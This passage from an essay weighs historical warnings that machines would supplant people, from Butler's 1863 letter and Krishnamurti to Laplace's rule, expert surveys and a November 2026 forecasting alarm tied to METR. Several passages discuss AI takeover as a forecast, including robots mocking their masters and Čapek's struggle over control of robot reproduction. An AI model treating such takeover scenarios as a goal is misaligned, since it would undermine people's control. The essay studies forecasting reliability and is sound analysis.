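The collection may also make specialists look worse than they were. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* observes that people who make public predictions expect AI sooner than people surveyed more randomly. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. So the typical specialist of that decade probably judged the timing better than Krishnamurti, who may have met mostly enthusiasts.

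Surveys have their own problems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) defends surveying AI researchers because they know the technology and its history, but cautions that they are not experts in forecasting. Their answers also depend heavily on how the question is framed. In 2023 researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so people who had thought the question through would be unlikely to give dates 69 years apart.

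Some specialists' forecasts have been very accurate. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly all of it right. His mistakes include predicting a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen and expecting AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 rather than 2022. But people remember the forecast partly because it succeeded, and Kokotajlo has since moved his dates for automated programming back and then forward again.

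Armstrong and Sotala gave a good reason why expertise helps so little with predicting dates. People learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Nobody could practise predicting human-level AI this way because it had never arrived. In a later paper on five famous AI predictions, summarised in Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, he and his colleagues found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. AI Impacts is less harsh in *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, guessing that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

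### "Earlier alarms failed, so this one will"

In the 2011 forum exchange about Thornton's notice, one member found it unsettling that someone had written about superhuman machines so long ago. He argued that if people expected such machines then, those who now say they are close are probably far off too. He added that later generations may laugh at us as we laugh at a man who called a calculator a thinking machine. Another member replied that an idea that did not come true in ten years might still come true in 170, just as the Wright brothers were right to expect to fly even though people who expected it 400 years ago were wrong.

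The reply shows that past failures do not prove that the next attempt will fail. But it gives us no way to tell whether we are like the Wright brothers or like someone trying to fly from a tower in 1600. The Wrights had a light petrol engine and their own wind-tunnel measurements, and anyone judging their chances in 1903 should have looked at those.

A rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can make the argument from past failure more exact. If something has happened in *s* of *n* trials, and we had no idea beforehand how often it would happen, Laplace's estimate of the chance that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Machines did not supplant people in any of the 163 years from Butler's letter to 2026, so *s* = 0 and *n* = 163. The estimated chance for the next year is therefore 1/165, or about 0.6 per cent. Over the next ten years, it is about 5.7 per cent.

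That figure is low, but not negligible for an event of this size. It also depends on the starting year. Counting from 1945, when the first electronic computers appeared, gives 1/83, or 1.2 per cent a year, and there seems to be little reason to count the years before computers existed.

Laplace's rule also treats every year as the same kind of trial. If a boy has failed to reach a shelf every day for eight years, the rule gives him about one chance in 2,900 of reaching it tomorrow. His height and how fast he is growing would be a better guide. Machines have also changed greatly since 1863, and far more people and money now go into improving them. If we count work on AI instead of years, and the next ten years contain as much of it as all the years so far, the rule gives a chance of about 50 per cent for the decade.

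In 2012, for example, Armstrong and Sotala suggested that the age of the Riemann hypothesis was a hint that a proof was probably not close. Laplace's rule would have given about an 8 per cent chance of a proof within the next 14 years, and one arrived in that time. This does not refute the rule, since events with an 8 per cent chance sometimes happen. But nobody could have learned from 153 years of failed human attempts that mathematicians would soon be working with machines like Claude.

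Past failures are also a less reliable guide when a warning concerns extinction, because if an earlier warning of that kind had come true, nobody would be alive to count it.

### "They foresaw it, so heed them"

Readers can just as easily be too impressed by warnings that came true. Suppose a thousand writers each make ten guesses about the distant future, and each guess has a 1 per cent chance of coming true. About a hundred will come true by luck. A book containing only those hundred would look impressive because readers would not see the roughly 9,900 wrong guesses.

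Butler's letter was right about some things and wrong about others. He noticed that watches were much smaller than the clocks they had developed from, and suggested that machines often shrink as they improve, which fits the history of computers well. In the same paragraph he wrote that watches might one day make clocks extinct, but clocks are still common. Krishnamurti could be wrong even about current events. In November 1985 he repeated a claim that Japan had given up competing with America in artificial intelligence, but the Japanese government's large programme in the field continued into the 1990s.

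Knowing what happened later also changes what readers find in a text. The Marginalian (2022) calls Butler "a century and a half ahead of his time" after describing the software that chooses what people read and watch. On 8 January 2025, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy posted Butler's letter online, remarking that the question of pausing or stopping AI was over 161 years old. TechSpot reported the post, called the letter "remarkably prophetic", and found Butler eerily accurate about our dependence on machines that regulate our lives by algorithm. Butler was writing about men who stoked and repaired steam engines, and his modern readers added the algorithms.

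Some of these readers also make Butler sound more like later writers than he was. Pessimists Archive presents him as a forerunner of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, and describes the successors he expected as "hostile creatures", though Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly. His demand to destroy every machine also went much further than a pause on one technology.

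The number of people who gave such warnings can also mislead, because people who repeat the same idea don't provide independent evidence for it. Taylor and Dorin trace how Butler's ideas reappeared in Forster and then in American science fiction magazines. In a 1933 story by Laurence Manning, robots laugh at people for believing that they are the masters of the machines they feed, tend and improve. The story makes the professor's argument in *Erewhon* more explicit. Such stories show that Butler's idea appealed to writers, but they add little evidence that it was true.

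Thornton wrote before Butler, so he reached the idea without him. Alfred Marshall may also have reached it independently, but his paper was not a warning. There are therefore far fewer independent warnings than texts.

The same caution applies to the alarm of November 2026. The AI Futures Project cited METR's report as its most important piece of evidence, and Mowshowitz describes many other people revising their predicted dates because of it. Mother Jones reports that the people who worry most about AI takeover form a small world. Two of those it quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board, are married to each other. None of this makes them wrong, but if METR has misjudged what is happening at Anthropic, many of the new forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

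### What the old texts are good for

Taylor and Dorin wrote their survey because they thought that people arguing about AI ignored everything before the 1940s. They found that the fear of machines taking over was the most common theme, and that most writers thought such machines were inevitable. Only the Czech playwright Karel Čapek seriously considered how people might keep control of how the machines reproduced. In his play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", the last thing the people have to bargain with is the secret formula for making more robots.

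Taylor and Dorin say that they searched mainly in English and so may have missed writers in other languages. Dubarle, who wrote in French, does not appear in their survey. They also say that the works they found may lean towards gloomy futures, and that most of the writers were young white men. The survey is therefore a good guide to how an idea spread among English-speaking writers, but not to what people in general expected of machines.

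Bullock warns against reading the past as steady progress towards the present. His chapter points out several similarities between Victorian ideas and modern AI, but adds that Babbage, Jevons and Marshall did not share a common project. One of them might devote his life to a question on which another spent a few evenings. The people who gave warnings did not share a project either. Butler was playing with evolution and theology, and Krishnamurti wanted his listeners to examine their own minds. Neither was trying to contribute to a debate about AI policy, so it is unfair to judge them as if they had been.

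AI safety writers have wondered whether this history is useful to them. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, under the name lukeprog, posted a timeline of early arguments that AI might cause a catastrophe, running from Butler's letter to 1993. Wei Dai, another forum member, doubted that the timeline had been worth Muehlhauser's time, since knowing who first had an idea does little to help people decide what to do now. Muehlhauser answered that the history discourages hero worship and helps people estimate how often others reach such ideas independently. He had also hoped to find a good idea that was new to him, but admitted that he had not.

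That admission supports Wei Dai's view, and so does the timeline's form. A list of dates and quotations cannot show how many of the writers had read one another, and without knowing that, we can't count the independent discoveries.

Another commenter, Dmytry, complained that the list was "cherry picked" because it left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, and Dmytry replied that people rarely argue against an idea until it becomes popular. But Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in print in 1960, and Eliot had Trost argue against the machines' triumph in 1879. Including them would have made the timeline more useful, because readers could have compared the arguments as well as the dates.

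Armstrong and Sotala also recommend comparing arguments when predictions come from non-experts. They say we have no reason to trust these people's instincts about AI, so we should try to judge what they wrote without knowing who wrote it. They suggest asking whether a prediction would seem more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. Butler's argument about competition passes this test, because the mill owner has to buy the faster loom no matter who points it out. Krishnamurti's statement that machines would outdo man in about ten years fails it, because he gave no reason for choosing ten years and only his reputation supports the number.
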